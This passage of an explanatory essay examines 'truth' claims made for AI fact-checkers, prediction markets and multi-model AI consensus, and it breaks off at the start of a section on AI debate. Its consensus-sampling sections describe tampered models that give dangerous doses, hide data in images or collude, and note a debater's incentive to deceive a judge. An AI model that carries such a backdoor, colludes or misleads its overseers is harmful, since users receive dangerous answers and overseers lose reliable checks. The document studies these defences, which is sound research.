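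The slogan may still have had some influence. A company that sells "truth" has little reason to publish how often its verdicts are wrong, and none of xAI's statements about the 2025 incidents includes an error rate. But X doesn't give one for Community Notes either, even though it describes them modestly. SpaceXAI could keep its slogan and still have experts score a random sample of Grok's verdicts each month and publish the results. X could do the same for displayed notes.

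A system's name may matter more to the people who use it. *@Grok Is This True?* reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew which model had written the verdict, their responses to Grok, but not to Perplexity, divided along party lines.

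## Forecast aggregation and prediction markets

Forecasts are easier to score than fact-checks because the event either happens by a stated date or it doesn't. Anyone who records the forecasts can measure their accuracy, even if the operator publishes no scores. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known prediction markets, still describe themselves as sources of truth, a description that conflates promises about prices, payouts and traders.

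### How to combine forecasts

Suppose five people put the chance that a bill will pass at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 98 per cent. The mean is 72 per cent. The median, or middle estimate, is 70, and would still be 70 if the most confident person had said 81.

Another method is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The five estimates become 0, 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 3.89, which average 1.31, or 79 per cent when converted back to a probability. This is higher than the mean because log-odds give more weight to the 98 per cent estimate, whose odds are 49 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for 80 per cent. The method works well if confident people know something the others don't, and badly if they are overconfident. Anyone who answers 100 per cent has infinite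 log-odds and decides the result alone.

Even this average can be too close to 50 per cent. If five people each arrive at 70 per cent from different evidence, the combined evidence may justify much more than 70. "Extremising" corrects for this by multiplying the average log-odds by a number above 1. Multiplying by 1.5 turns the 79 per cent into 88. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) cites research from 2014 in which extremising improved underconfident forecasts. But if all five had read the same newspaper article, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and extremising would exaggerate any mistake in it.

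### How a price becomes a probability

If a contract that pays $1 if an event happens is trading at 62 cents, it is worth buying for anyone who thinks the chance is above 62 per cent and worth selling for anyone who thinks it is lower. Trading moves the price until buying and selling balance, and people read a price of 62 cents as a 62 per cent chance that the event will happen.

The price need not equal the traders' average belief, a point Le credits to a 2006 paper by Charles Manski. Suppose one group has $60 and thinks an event has a 65 per cent chance, another has $40 and thinks it has a 5 per cent chance, and each spends everything on the side it thinks is underpriced. At 60 cents, the first group can buy 100 "yes" contracts. The second can buy 100 "no" contracts at 40 cents each, so the market balances. The price implies a 60 per cent chance, but the average belief, weighted by money,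 is 41 per cent. Real traders usually hold some money back, which tends to narrow the gap, but checking whether the price is a good probability requires comparing prices with outcomes.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The table shows scores for two imaginary forecasters.

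| Event | Outcome | Bold forecast | Squared error | Cautious forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | | | 0.125 | | 0.25 |

The cautious forecaster was perfectly calibrated, since half of the events given a 50 per cent chance happened, but the forecasts didn't show which events were more likely. The bold forecaster put D on the wrong side of 50 per cent and still scored better.

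A single failed forecast of 90 per cent proves little, because one in ten such forecasts should fail. If this forecaster's "90 per cent" really means 70, a failure is three times as likely, so one failure is a reason for mild suspicion. Over 100 such forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would expect about 10 failures, with a standard deviation of 3, and would have 30 or more only about once in 40 million sets of 100. This assumes that the events are independent, which a hundred contracts on one election are not, since they can all fail for the same reason.

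### What the platforms claim and what researchers find

Polymarket's *What are prediction markets* equates prices with probabilities and promises "unbiased and accurate probabilities in real time" under the heading "Trust the markets". Another page of Polymarket's documentation more carefully describes the price as the market's belief in the probability. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, has called prediction markets "quintessential truth machines", and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in *Investing in Kalshi*, calls the company "the truth mechanism we need".

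Polymarket's terms of use make far weaker claims than its marketing. According to Columbia Journalism Review, they require users to acknowledge that they "are not relying on any of the information on ...". S&P likewise advertised its ratings as objective but told investors not to rely on them.

The industry has a good case on accuracy. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored daily forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election. Kalshi, Polymarket, the Betfair betting exchange and British bookmakers had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252 (lower is better). Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states. People who had made more than 100 trades accounted for 93 per cent of Kalshi's volume, and the side they took had no connection with how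 their neighbourhoods voted. This weakens the criticism that Kalshi's traders, 86 per cent of whom were men, were too unlike the electorate to be right. Crane and Strumpf also cite a study in which Kalshi's markets predicted inflation and unemployment figures at least as well as a survey of economists.

Kalshi supplied the trading data, which is a limitation, but a bigger one is that all the daily scores for the national race depend on one outcome. A market that priced Donald Trump at 59 cents every day would score 0.168, and a model that gave him 50 per cent would score 0.25. The market would score better only because it gave the eventual winner a slightly higher probability. The battleground states add less evidence than the same number of independent races would, because they tend to swing together. In 24 contests for the House of Representatives, one of the poll-based models scored 0.192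 and Kalshi scored 0.241. Those House markets opened only six days before the election and attracted less than $250,000 in total, so they are a weak test of how well a busy market forecasts, but they show that a price on a reputable exchange can be a poor forecast.

Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang reached a less flattering conclusion in *Prediction Markets?*, which covers more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the same campaign. On the eve of the election, 93 per cent of PredictIt's markets pointed to the right outcome, compared with 78 per cent of Kalshi's and 67 per cent of Polymarket's. These percentages are not grades, because favourites priced at 67 cents should win only 67 per cent of the time, and the exchanges listed different questions, some harder than others. Stronger evidence against the claim that prices are probabilities is that the same contract traded at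 different prices on different exchanges, since at most one of those prices can have been the right probability.

Le's study is much larger, with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. It estimates how much the log-odds of a price must be multiplied to match what happened. If prices are calibrated, the multiplier is 1. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week before they closed, it was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a chance of about 83 per cent. A separate calculation found that a price of 75 cents corresponded to a chance of 89 per cent in political markets but 69 per cent in weather markets. About half of the variation between topics, time periods and trade sizes may be noise. But political prices tend to be too close to 50 per cent on both platforms, which contradicts the description "unbiased".

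In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied 23 million trades on Kalshi's sports markets and found that prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but not near the end. Kalshi also charged too much for parlays, which pay only if several results all occur, and the overcharge grew with the number of results.

Supporters can point to very low average scores. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.0256 for Polymarket's busiest markets 12 hours before they settled, while sports betting odds usually score between 0.18 and 0.22. But a nearly settled question is easier to forecast than the result of an even match. A fair comparison scores two forecasters on the same questions, as Karvetski's test on central bank decisions did. Over 25 meetings, the rival firm's panel averaged 0.102 and Polymarket a slightly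 worse 0.126.

### One weekend, three complaints

A prediction market can fail because its prices are badly calibrated, which only a long record of settled contracts will reveal. It can also fail because traders disagree with the operator about what a contract meant, or because somebody manipulates the price or trades on secret information. A customer who has only been told that the market is a "truth machine" can't tell these failures apart. Better forecasts or more traders wouldn't fix an ambiguous contract.

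All three complaints arose over one weekend. Just after 1 a.m. Eastern time on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The evening before, Polymarket gave a 1 per cent chance that he would be out of power by the end of the month, and Kalshi's last price before the strikes was about 2 cents. The Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* counts these low prices against the markets and remarks that "we still need the news". They are weak evidence of poor calibration, since an event priced at 2 cents should happen once in every 50 cases.

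The bigger dispute was over what Kalshi's contract meant. Its title was "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", and many buyers assumed that his death would count. But under the terms, if he left office solely because he died, Kalshi would pay everyone according to "the last traded price (prior to the death)". Somebody who had bought 100 contracts at 2 cents and expected $100 was due about $2. Mansour explained that US-regulated exchanges may not let people profit directly from a death.

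Kalshi made the confusion worse. *Kalshi's Botched Khamenei Market Could Be A Problem* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports that the company kept the market on its front page while rumours of Khamenei's death spread, and announced on X that the odds had reached 68 per cent. Kalshi then issued a clarification promising to settle at the last price before "confirmed reporting of death". Since nobody had yet confirmed the death, traders could still push up the price at which Kalshi would pay them. Kalshi restored the original rule in a second clarification.

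Kalshi settled at the price just before the strikes, refunded all fees and reimbursed people who had bought later at higher prices. Mansour put the cost at $2.2 million and said that no trader had lost money, although some traders posted records that they said showed losses. Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that two days after the strikes, the company filed an amendment adding its existing way of settling such contracts to its general rulebook. The amendment also lets Kalshi halt trading if it reasonably believes that the subject of a contract has died or is about to die.

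Adam Risch and Yonatan Gliksman filed a class action against Kalshi in a federal court in California on 5 March (*Risch v Kalshi complaint*, 2026). Fox Business' *Prediction market Kalshi sued over $54M Iranian leader bets* quotes their argument that the contract's language was "clear, unambiguous and binary" and Kalshi's conduct "deceptive". Kalshi says the exception was in the published rules from the start. Both sides have a point, because anyone who opened the rules could find the exception, but the company was advertising the contract's title.

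Other exchanges handled the same death differently.

| Exchange | Question | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Out as supreme leader? | Paid the last price before the strikes |
| Polymarket | Out by 28 February? | Delayed payment while traders argued over when news reports had confirmed the death |
| Gemini | Still supreme leader on a later date? | Resolved to "no" |
| PredictIt | Out of office by 1 May? | Resolved to "yes" |

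On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, and others then have a limited time to challenge it. If someone does, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the answer. Polymarket's rules for the Khamenei contract required "a consensus of credible reporting", and traders fought over whether there had been one before midnight. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that the company had still not paid anyone on 3 March, with more than $115 million wagered. By then nobody seriously doubted that Khamenei was dead. An exchange settles contracts, so its payout can be correct under the contract but still give a strange answer to the question in the market's title.

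Kalshi responded better than most companies in the older industries. It paid customers back within days and clarified its rule on deaths, although it kept the rule that had caused the dispute. Its promise of truth probably had little to do with this response. The company was trying to attract banks and fund managers, who want contracts to settle predictably, and $2.2 million was a small price for keeping them interested. Mansour did not concede that the contract was badly designed, and said the lesson was to display the rules more clearly.

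### Insiders and manipulators

The third complaint was about suspected insider trading. Six Polymarket accounts made about $1 million by betting that the United States would strike Iran by 28 February, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by The Event Horizon. All six were created that month and had bet only on the timing of US strikes. They bought some of their contracts for about 10 cents, hours before the first explosions. Corvinak's *Polymarket the wisdom of the crowd or a market for insiders* (2026) describes similar suspicions about bets on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A US case over the Maduro bets reached jury selection in December.

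Marketing a prediction market as a way to find the truth may affect what its operator counts as a failure. An insider who buys at 10 cents and pushes the price towards the right answer has helped if the market exists to produce accurate prices, but has cheated the seller if it exists to let people trade on fair terms. O'Boyle reported in March 2026 that the rulebook of Polymarket's global site did not ban trading on inside knowledge, and that the site did not check its customers' identities. Lax rules also attract customers, so Polymarket may have chosen them more for growth than for accurate prices.

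Manipulation makes prices less accurate, at least briefly. One rich trader can move the price a long way in a market with little trading. Corvinak points out that a correct final price doesn't prove the earlier prices were sound. But outsiders can easily mistake a confident bet for manipulation. Crane and Strumpf recount a case from October 2024, when the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that someone was manipulating Polymarket's prices in Trump's favour. He withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

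### The bets that nobody placed

In June 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Polymarket had been paying creators to make videos of themselves winning bets. The newspaper examined more than 1,100 videos and found that about 70 per cent showed bets that nobody had placed, with apparent winnings of $1.9 million. *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (Masnick, 2026) summarises the investigation. Creators filmed on a copy of the site at an address spelled "Poiymarket" and sent their videos to Polymarket for review. They said the company asked them to refilm videos that looked obviously fake. Some videos used false or outdated news to show about $1 million in winnings on bets that would have lost $166,000.

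Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Polymarket allegedly faked trades* that Polymarket said it was carrying out "a comprehensive audit of active promotional content". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates derivatives, and the Federal Trade Commission did not immediately answer *Fortune*'s questions. Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, wrote to the CFTC to ask whether it was investigating and whether an exchange may advertise with fake trades (Senator Curtis's office, 2026). They requested answers by 10 July.

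The videos show that Polymarket described its product differently to different people, though they have no bearing on whether its prices are accurate. The company told journalists about a truth machine, and it showed young people on social media someone like themselves winning $100,000 because Trump had said "McDonald's". Most traders can't profit like that in a market with accurate prices, since one trader's gain is another's loss.

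### Financial contract or bet?

Whether a prediction market is a forecasting tool or a form of gambling also determines who regulates it. The Commodity Exchange Act puts the CFTC in charge of swaps and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else. If a contract on a football match is a swap, Kalshi can argue that federal law overrides state gambling law and that no state may require it to hold a betting licence. Kalshi has had CFTC approval as an exchange since before it launched in 2021. Polymarket's main site operates offshore, and in 2022 the CFTC fined the company $1.4 million for running an unregistered market.

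The industry argues that a national exchange can't work under 50 sets of gambling rules, and that its contracts help people manage risk. Mansour defended the Khamenei market by arguing that a change of leader in Iran affects oil prices and national security. The argument about risk is reasonable for wars, elections and inflation, but about 90 per cent of Kalshi's trading volume is sports betting, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026). A federal judge in Connecticut ruled that sports contracts are not swaps and wrote that it was "not apparent" what hedging function they serve, InGame reports. Arkansas called most of Kalshi's business "a pocket-sized bookie" when it joined the states taking action, according to Law360's *Ark. Calls Kalshi 'Pocket-Sized Bookie' In Latest State Action*.

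A record of accurate prices doesn't settle whether a prediction market is a form of bookmaking, because bookmakers' odds are forecasts too. In Crane and Strumpf's comparison, British bookmakers did about as well as Kalshi.

Courts have split. Kalshi won against New Jersey in the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. A federal judge permanently blocked Arizona's criminal case against the company (Cross, *Federal Judge Permanently Blocks Arizona’s Criminal Case Against Kalshi on Preemption Grounds*). In October 2026, a judge in Chicago found that Kalshi's championship contracts were probably swaps and that Illinois probably couldn't require a sports betting licence, but put off deciding on the state's tax (Tupikova, 2026, *Federal Judge Blocks Illinois Licensing of Kalshi's Sports Contracts*).

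Kalshi lost in other courts. In July, a New York federal court refused to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets* (2026). In August, the Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada and held that trading Kalshi's sports contracts is gambling, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* (2026).

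The CFTC has taken the exchanges' side. According to the trade article *Kalshi Notches Another Legal Win as Feds Step Up Jurisdictional Defense*, New York demanded more than $36 billion in damages and tried to stop Kalshi from offering event contracts nationwide, and on 11 August the agency then used emergency powers to order the exchange to keep operating. Around the start of December, the CFTC released a final rule on event contracts. Sieroty (2026), in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot*, reports that Kalshi lawyer William Havemann argues the rule makes the Ninth Circuit's decision moot.

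The label determines which duties an exchange has, but not whether anyone checks its accuracy. According to Curtis and Schiff, states and tribes require gambling companies to hold licences, enforce age limits, help problem gamblers, follow advertising rules and monitor for cheating. These requirements would protect customers, and the advertising rules might have caught the fake videos, but none would require an exchange to publish how often its 70-cent contracts pay out.

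New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to review its defeat. On 7 December, Kalshi urged the justices to wait, arguing that the CFTC's new rules should change the case, but Nevada wants them to take it now (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi Doesn’t Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does*).

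## Consensus among AI models

Traders in a prediction market lose money when they are wrong, and the market works best when they know different things. A consensus mechanism asks several AI models the same question, but the models have nothing at stake and may have learned from many of the same web pages. People usually justify trusting the models' agreement by citing Condorcet's jury theorem.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

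In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a jury whose members vote independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. The larger the jury, the more likely its majority is to be right, and a large enough jury is almost certain to be. Suppose five judges are each right 80 per cent of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

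The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways that exactly three or exactly four of the five judges can be right. If the five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge. They also agree on every question, so their agreement adds no evidence that an answer is right.

Real panels fall between these extremes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a computer program was correct. In their model, each judge's error has a part of its own and a part it shares with the rest of the panel. Extra judges cancel out only the first part, so even an infinitely large panel has an error rate of

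Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) ÷ √ρ).

Here p is each judge's accuracy, ρ is the strength of the shared part and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and Hai measured an average ρ of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. If ρ is 0.6 and each judge is right 80 per cent of the time, the infinite panel is wrong 14 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for Condorcet's five independent judges.

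Asking one model repeatedly is even worse, because the median correlation (ρ) between its answers was 1.00. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. For 77 per cent of the questions, at least 40 of the 50 answers were the same, and that answer was wrong for 48 per cent of those questions.

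### Consensus sampling, step by step

Kalai and colleagues do without the assumption of independence. Their algorithm, consensus sampling, assumes instead that at least s of the k models are safe, without knowing which ones. It works only with models that can report how likely they were to produce any given answer. For each question, it follows these steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an answer.
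2. Look up the probability that each of the k models would have given that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k.
4. Deliver the answer with a probability equal to that ratio. Otherwise, discard it and return to step 1.
5. After R rounds without a delivery, abstain.

The ratio is close to 1 when all the models are about equally likely to give the answer, and close to 0 when only one would. Suppose three models each answer a question about the dose of a medicine. Models 1 and 2 are safe and somebody has tampered with model 3, so k is 3 and s is 2.

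| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of delivery if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.450 | 72% |
| "Ask a pharmacist" | 0.299 | 0.399 | 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.249 | 70% |
| Dangerous dose | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.3% |

In any one round, the chance of drawing and delivering a particular answer is the average of its two smallest probabilities, because the average of all three cancels out. Adding up these chances for every answer gives Z, the chance that a round delivers any answer, which is about 0.5 here. The algorithm abstains if all R rounds fail, which has a probability of (1 − Z)ᴿ, or about 6 per cent when R is 4.

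The same reasoning gives the safety bound. The average of the s smallest probabilities can't be higher than the average for the s safest models. The algorithm has at most R chances to deliver an unsafe answer, so its risk is at most R times the average risk of those models. In the example, the bound is 4 × 0.1 per cent, or 0.4 per cent, and the actual risk is 0.2 per cent. Picking a model at random and using its answer would give the dangerous dose 30 per cent of the time.

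Now suppose that all three models learned from the same outdated dosing table, so models 1 and 2 have the same probabilities as model 3. The average of the two smallest probabilities then equals the average of all three, and the algorithm delivers whatever it draws first, which is the dangerous dose 90 per cent of the time. The bound still holds, but it is now 4 × 90, or 360 per cent, and a bound above 100 per cent rules nothing out. The algorithm also never abstains, so an operator watching for disagreement would see no sign of a problem.

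Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images. Two sources were ordinary samples from an image generator, and the third invisibly hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts when R was 1 and on none when R was 4. The researchers call this a sanity check because the tampered source was unusually easy to catch. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12 per cent.

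The algorithm suits yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers better than long texts. Two safe models may word the same long piece of advice so differently that neither would have written the other's version, and the algorithm would then abstain nearly every time.

### Relative safety and the cost of abstaining

The guarantee covers safety relative to the safest models in the group, not truth, and it means little unless those models are safe. Kalai and colleagues write that assuming that s of the models are safe is "neither trivial nor inherently justified". They also accept that the method may discard the best answer, because a lone "genius" model could be the malicious one. If only model 1 had access to this year's revised dosing table, the algorithm would treat its correct answer as suspicious.

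The procedure declines by design to answer some questions, about 6 per cent of them, and an operator that describes the procedure can tell users this in advance. Users who were told that the product finds the truth will probably mistake a refusal for a malfunction and complain. The operator can reduce the complaints by raising R from 4 to 8, which cuts abstentions to about 0.4 per cent but doubles the permitted risk. Users would not see the added risk, so the product would seem to work better.

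Researchers can see abstention as a defect too. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes consensus sampling for relying on frequent abstention, and proposes a version that always answers. If all R rounds fail, the new algorithm returns one of the answers it had rejected. The paper's definition of a working system requires that a response remain possible, "although it may be risky". The paper reports better results than original consensus sampling when unsafe models collude, and proves that the added risk becomes negligible as R grows.

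That proof is less reassuring when the models overlap very little. If Z is 0.01 and R is 10, all the rounds fail 90 per cent of the time, so the new algorithm would nearly always choose from rejected answers. In the dose example, where the overlap is good, about 60 per cent of rejected answers are the dangerous dose.

### How often models are wrong together

The safety bound is only useful if the models don't share their worst mistakes, and several studies from 2026 found that they share many. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, by the variance factor used earlier for clustered verdicts. The majority was right 72 per cent of the time, no better than the best single judge, whereas the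 majority of nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

The ground truth in that study was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. Legal questions usually have firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 expert-reviewed multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3 per cent, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

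The vote did better than picking one of the 15 models at random, which would have averaged about 75 per cent. But a vote among 15 independent judges with that accuracy would have reached about 98 per cent. Some models were also much weaker than others (the worst scored 57.7 per cent), and a simple vote counts them all equally.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) points out that a vote can't produce an answer that none of the models gave. All 67 models that Chen tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), so no way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8 per cent. Chen also proves that the usual measure, the correlation between pairs of models, isn't enough to work out how often all the models fail together.

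| Question | Models that are wrong in test 1 | Models that are wrong in test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both tests, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair of models shares one error, so the accuracy and pairwise correlations are identical. Yet the majority answer is right on one question in the first test and three in the second. The second test also has a question that every model gets wrong, while the first has none. An operator that publishes only a correlation therefore omits what users most need to know, which is how often most or all of the models are wrong at once.

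Buying models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and only the second depends on correlation. In one comparison based on readings of the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims, because about half of it came from the models' individual error rates.

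Better models make fewer errors but seem to share more of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models. The three leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Adding weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its independent information from the equivalent of 1.9 votes to 3.8. But the extra judges also have to be accurate enough for this to help, since the enlarged panel scored 91.5 per cent, while those three leading judges on their own scored 93.3.

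### When agreement is good evidence

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. One model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and a panel of four models from different families then solved the problem without seeing the solutions or one another's work. Liu used the panel's most common answer to pick a solution. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method was right 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for the most common answer among the 12 solutions. On a larger mathematics test and a science test, the panel also matched or beat four AI systems that other researchers had trained to grade solutions.

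Liu's result is compatible with the others because the comparisons were different. Liu compared the panel with one model's repeated answers and with trained graders, while both Kohli and Manrique et al. compared their panels with the best single model. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. A panel is therefore most useful to somebody who hasn't tested the models and doesn't know which is best for the question.

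The form of the answer also matters. Models that fail a mathematics problem usually disagree because it has many wrong answers, whereas a multiple-choice question has only a few, and one of them is often tempting. If each failing model has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the most popular wrong answer, four failing models will all choose it once in 10,000 times. If the chance is 80 per cent, they will all choose it 41 per cent of the time.

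Liu's figures fit this pattern. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5 per cent of the time on the larger mathematics test, 76.9 per cent on the science test and 70.2 per cent on a general knowledge test with ten options per question. Agreement was still informative in science, where the panel was right only 37 per cent of the time overall. But a product that treated unanimous science answers as true would have been wrong on nearly one in four of them.

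More sophisticated voting methods have had mixed results. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) describes tests on questions that offer a plausible falsehood alongside a non-committal answer such as "I don't know". A majority vote chose the falsehood 36.4 per cent of the time and the best single model 33.7 per cent. A system trained to weigh the models' answers chose it 26.1 per cent of the time, often by choosing the non-committal answer when the models were split, which is close to abstaining. Kohli found that established methods of weighting votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

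### Products sold on agreement

Perplexity was one of two companies that brought multi-model comparison to ordinary users in early 2026. Its Model Council sends a question to three leading models, and a fourth merges their replies. The launch listing, Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity*, promises "a higher-confidence answer". According to CIOL, showing where the models agree and diverge gives users signals about "confidence, uncertainty and potential blind spots". Disagreement can expose one model's blind spot, but if all three share a blind spot, users see the same agreement they would see if the models were right.

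Microsoft followed on 30 March with two features for Researcher, the research assistant in its Copilot software. In Critique, one model drafts a report and another reviews it. In Council, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each write a full report, and a third model summarises where they agree. The company's launch post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), says these features "raise the bar for accuracy, depth, and confidence". On its help page, Microsoft tells users they can compare the reports and choose between them "with higher confidence".

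None of these passages promises the truth, but "confidence" is ambiguous. It can mean the probability that an answer is right or how sure the user feels. When models share a mistake, their agreement makes the user surer without making the answer more likely to be right. In an article about AI advisers for executives, Thomson Reuters says Model Council's main selling point is that it treats disagreement between models as a signal, and adds that agreement indicates confidence. Thomson Reuters also warns that the most important research findings on such systems concern the danger of agreement.

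Microsoft published test results for Critique, which scored 7 points higher than the best rival on 100 research tasks. An OpenAI model graded the reports, and Critique itself uses OpenAI models, so the grader may have missed some of the same errors Critique missed. The launch post gives no scores for Council and no figure for how often its two reports agree on something false. Still, both companies' products show users where models disagree, which gives a careful user some of the benefit of an abstention.

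### What an incident report would need

Suppose every model on a panel recommends the same wrong dose and a patient takes it. Reporting that "all the models agreed" would explain why nobody stopped the answer but not why it was wrong, so the operator would need to record more than the agreement.

| Entry | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Question and ground truth | The exact wording, the correct dose, and the source and date of that dose |
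| Individual answers | Each model's version and its reply before any merging or summary |
| Decision rule | The voting threshold, or the values of k, s and R, and the usual abstention rate |
| Shared inputs | Any prompt, document or search result that more than one model used |
| Record of agreement | How often unanimous answers about doses had been wrong before |
| Cause | Why the models made the same mistake, and which other answers it may affect |

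Whether an operator treats a unanimous mistake as an expected error or a breakdown depends on whether it has measured how often the panel is right when it agrees. Kohli's nine judges were right in 90.9 per cent of their unanimous verdicts, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if their errors were independent. An operator relying on Condorcet's theorem would therefore expect only one unanimous verdict in 10,000 to be wrong, and would look for a special cause when it happened. An operator that had measured the panel would expect a mistake in about one of every 11 unanimous verdicts.

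Manrique and colleagues' analysis of their ten hardest questions is a useful example of how to identify the cause of a failure. Some questions referred to a document the models had not received, and one depended on a court ruling more recent than their training data. In other cases, the right option was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid. One question was faulty, with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Each cause needs a different remedy, and adding more models would not fix any of them.

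Operators can find some shared errors before anyone is harmed. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error, and the operator can count it without knowing the right answer. The method misses cases in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so finding no errors this way doesn't prove that there are none.

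The operator should also record abstentions, though a single one is not an incident. If the rate jumps from 6 to 20 per cent, the models' answers overlap less often, perhaps because one company has updated its model. A fall to zero is more worrying, because it can look like an improvement when every model has learned the same mistake.

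## Debate between AI systems

When several models answer a question separately, they can all make the same mistake without anyone noticing. A debate rewards one model when the other loses, which encourages it to look for the mistake.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. It has five rules:

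1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or average temperatures, because each side uses only the argument most likely to win.

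The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system that plays many debate games should learn that honesty wins. Irving and colleagues presented the claim as a hypothesis and wrote that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Their instruction to the judge mentions truth, but the reward depends only on which debater the judge picks.

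### What the complexity result assumes

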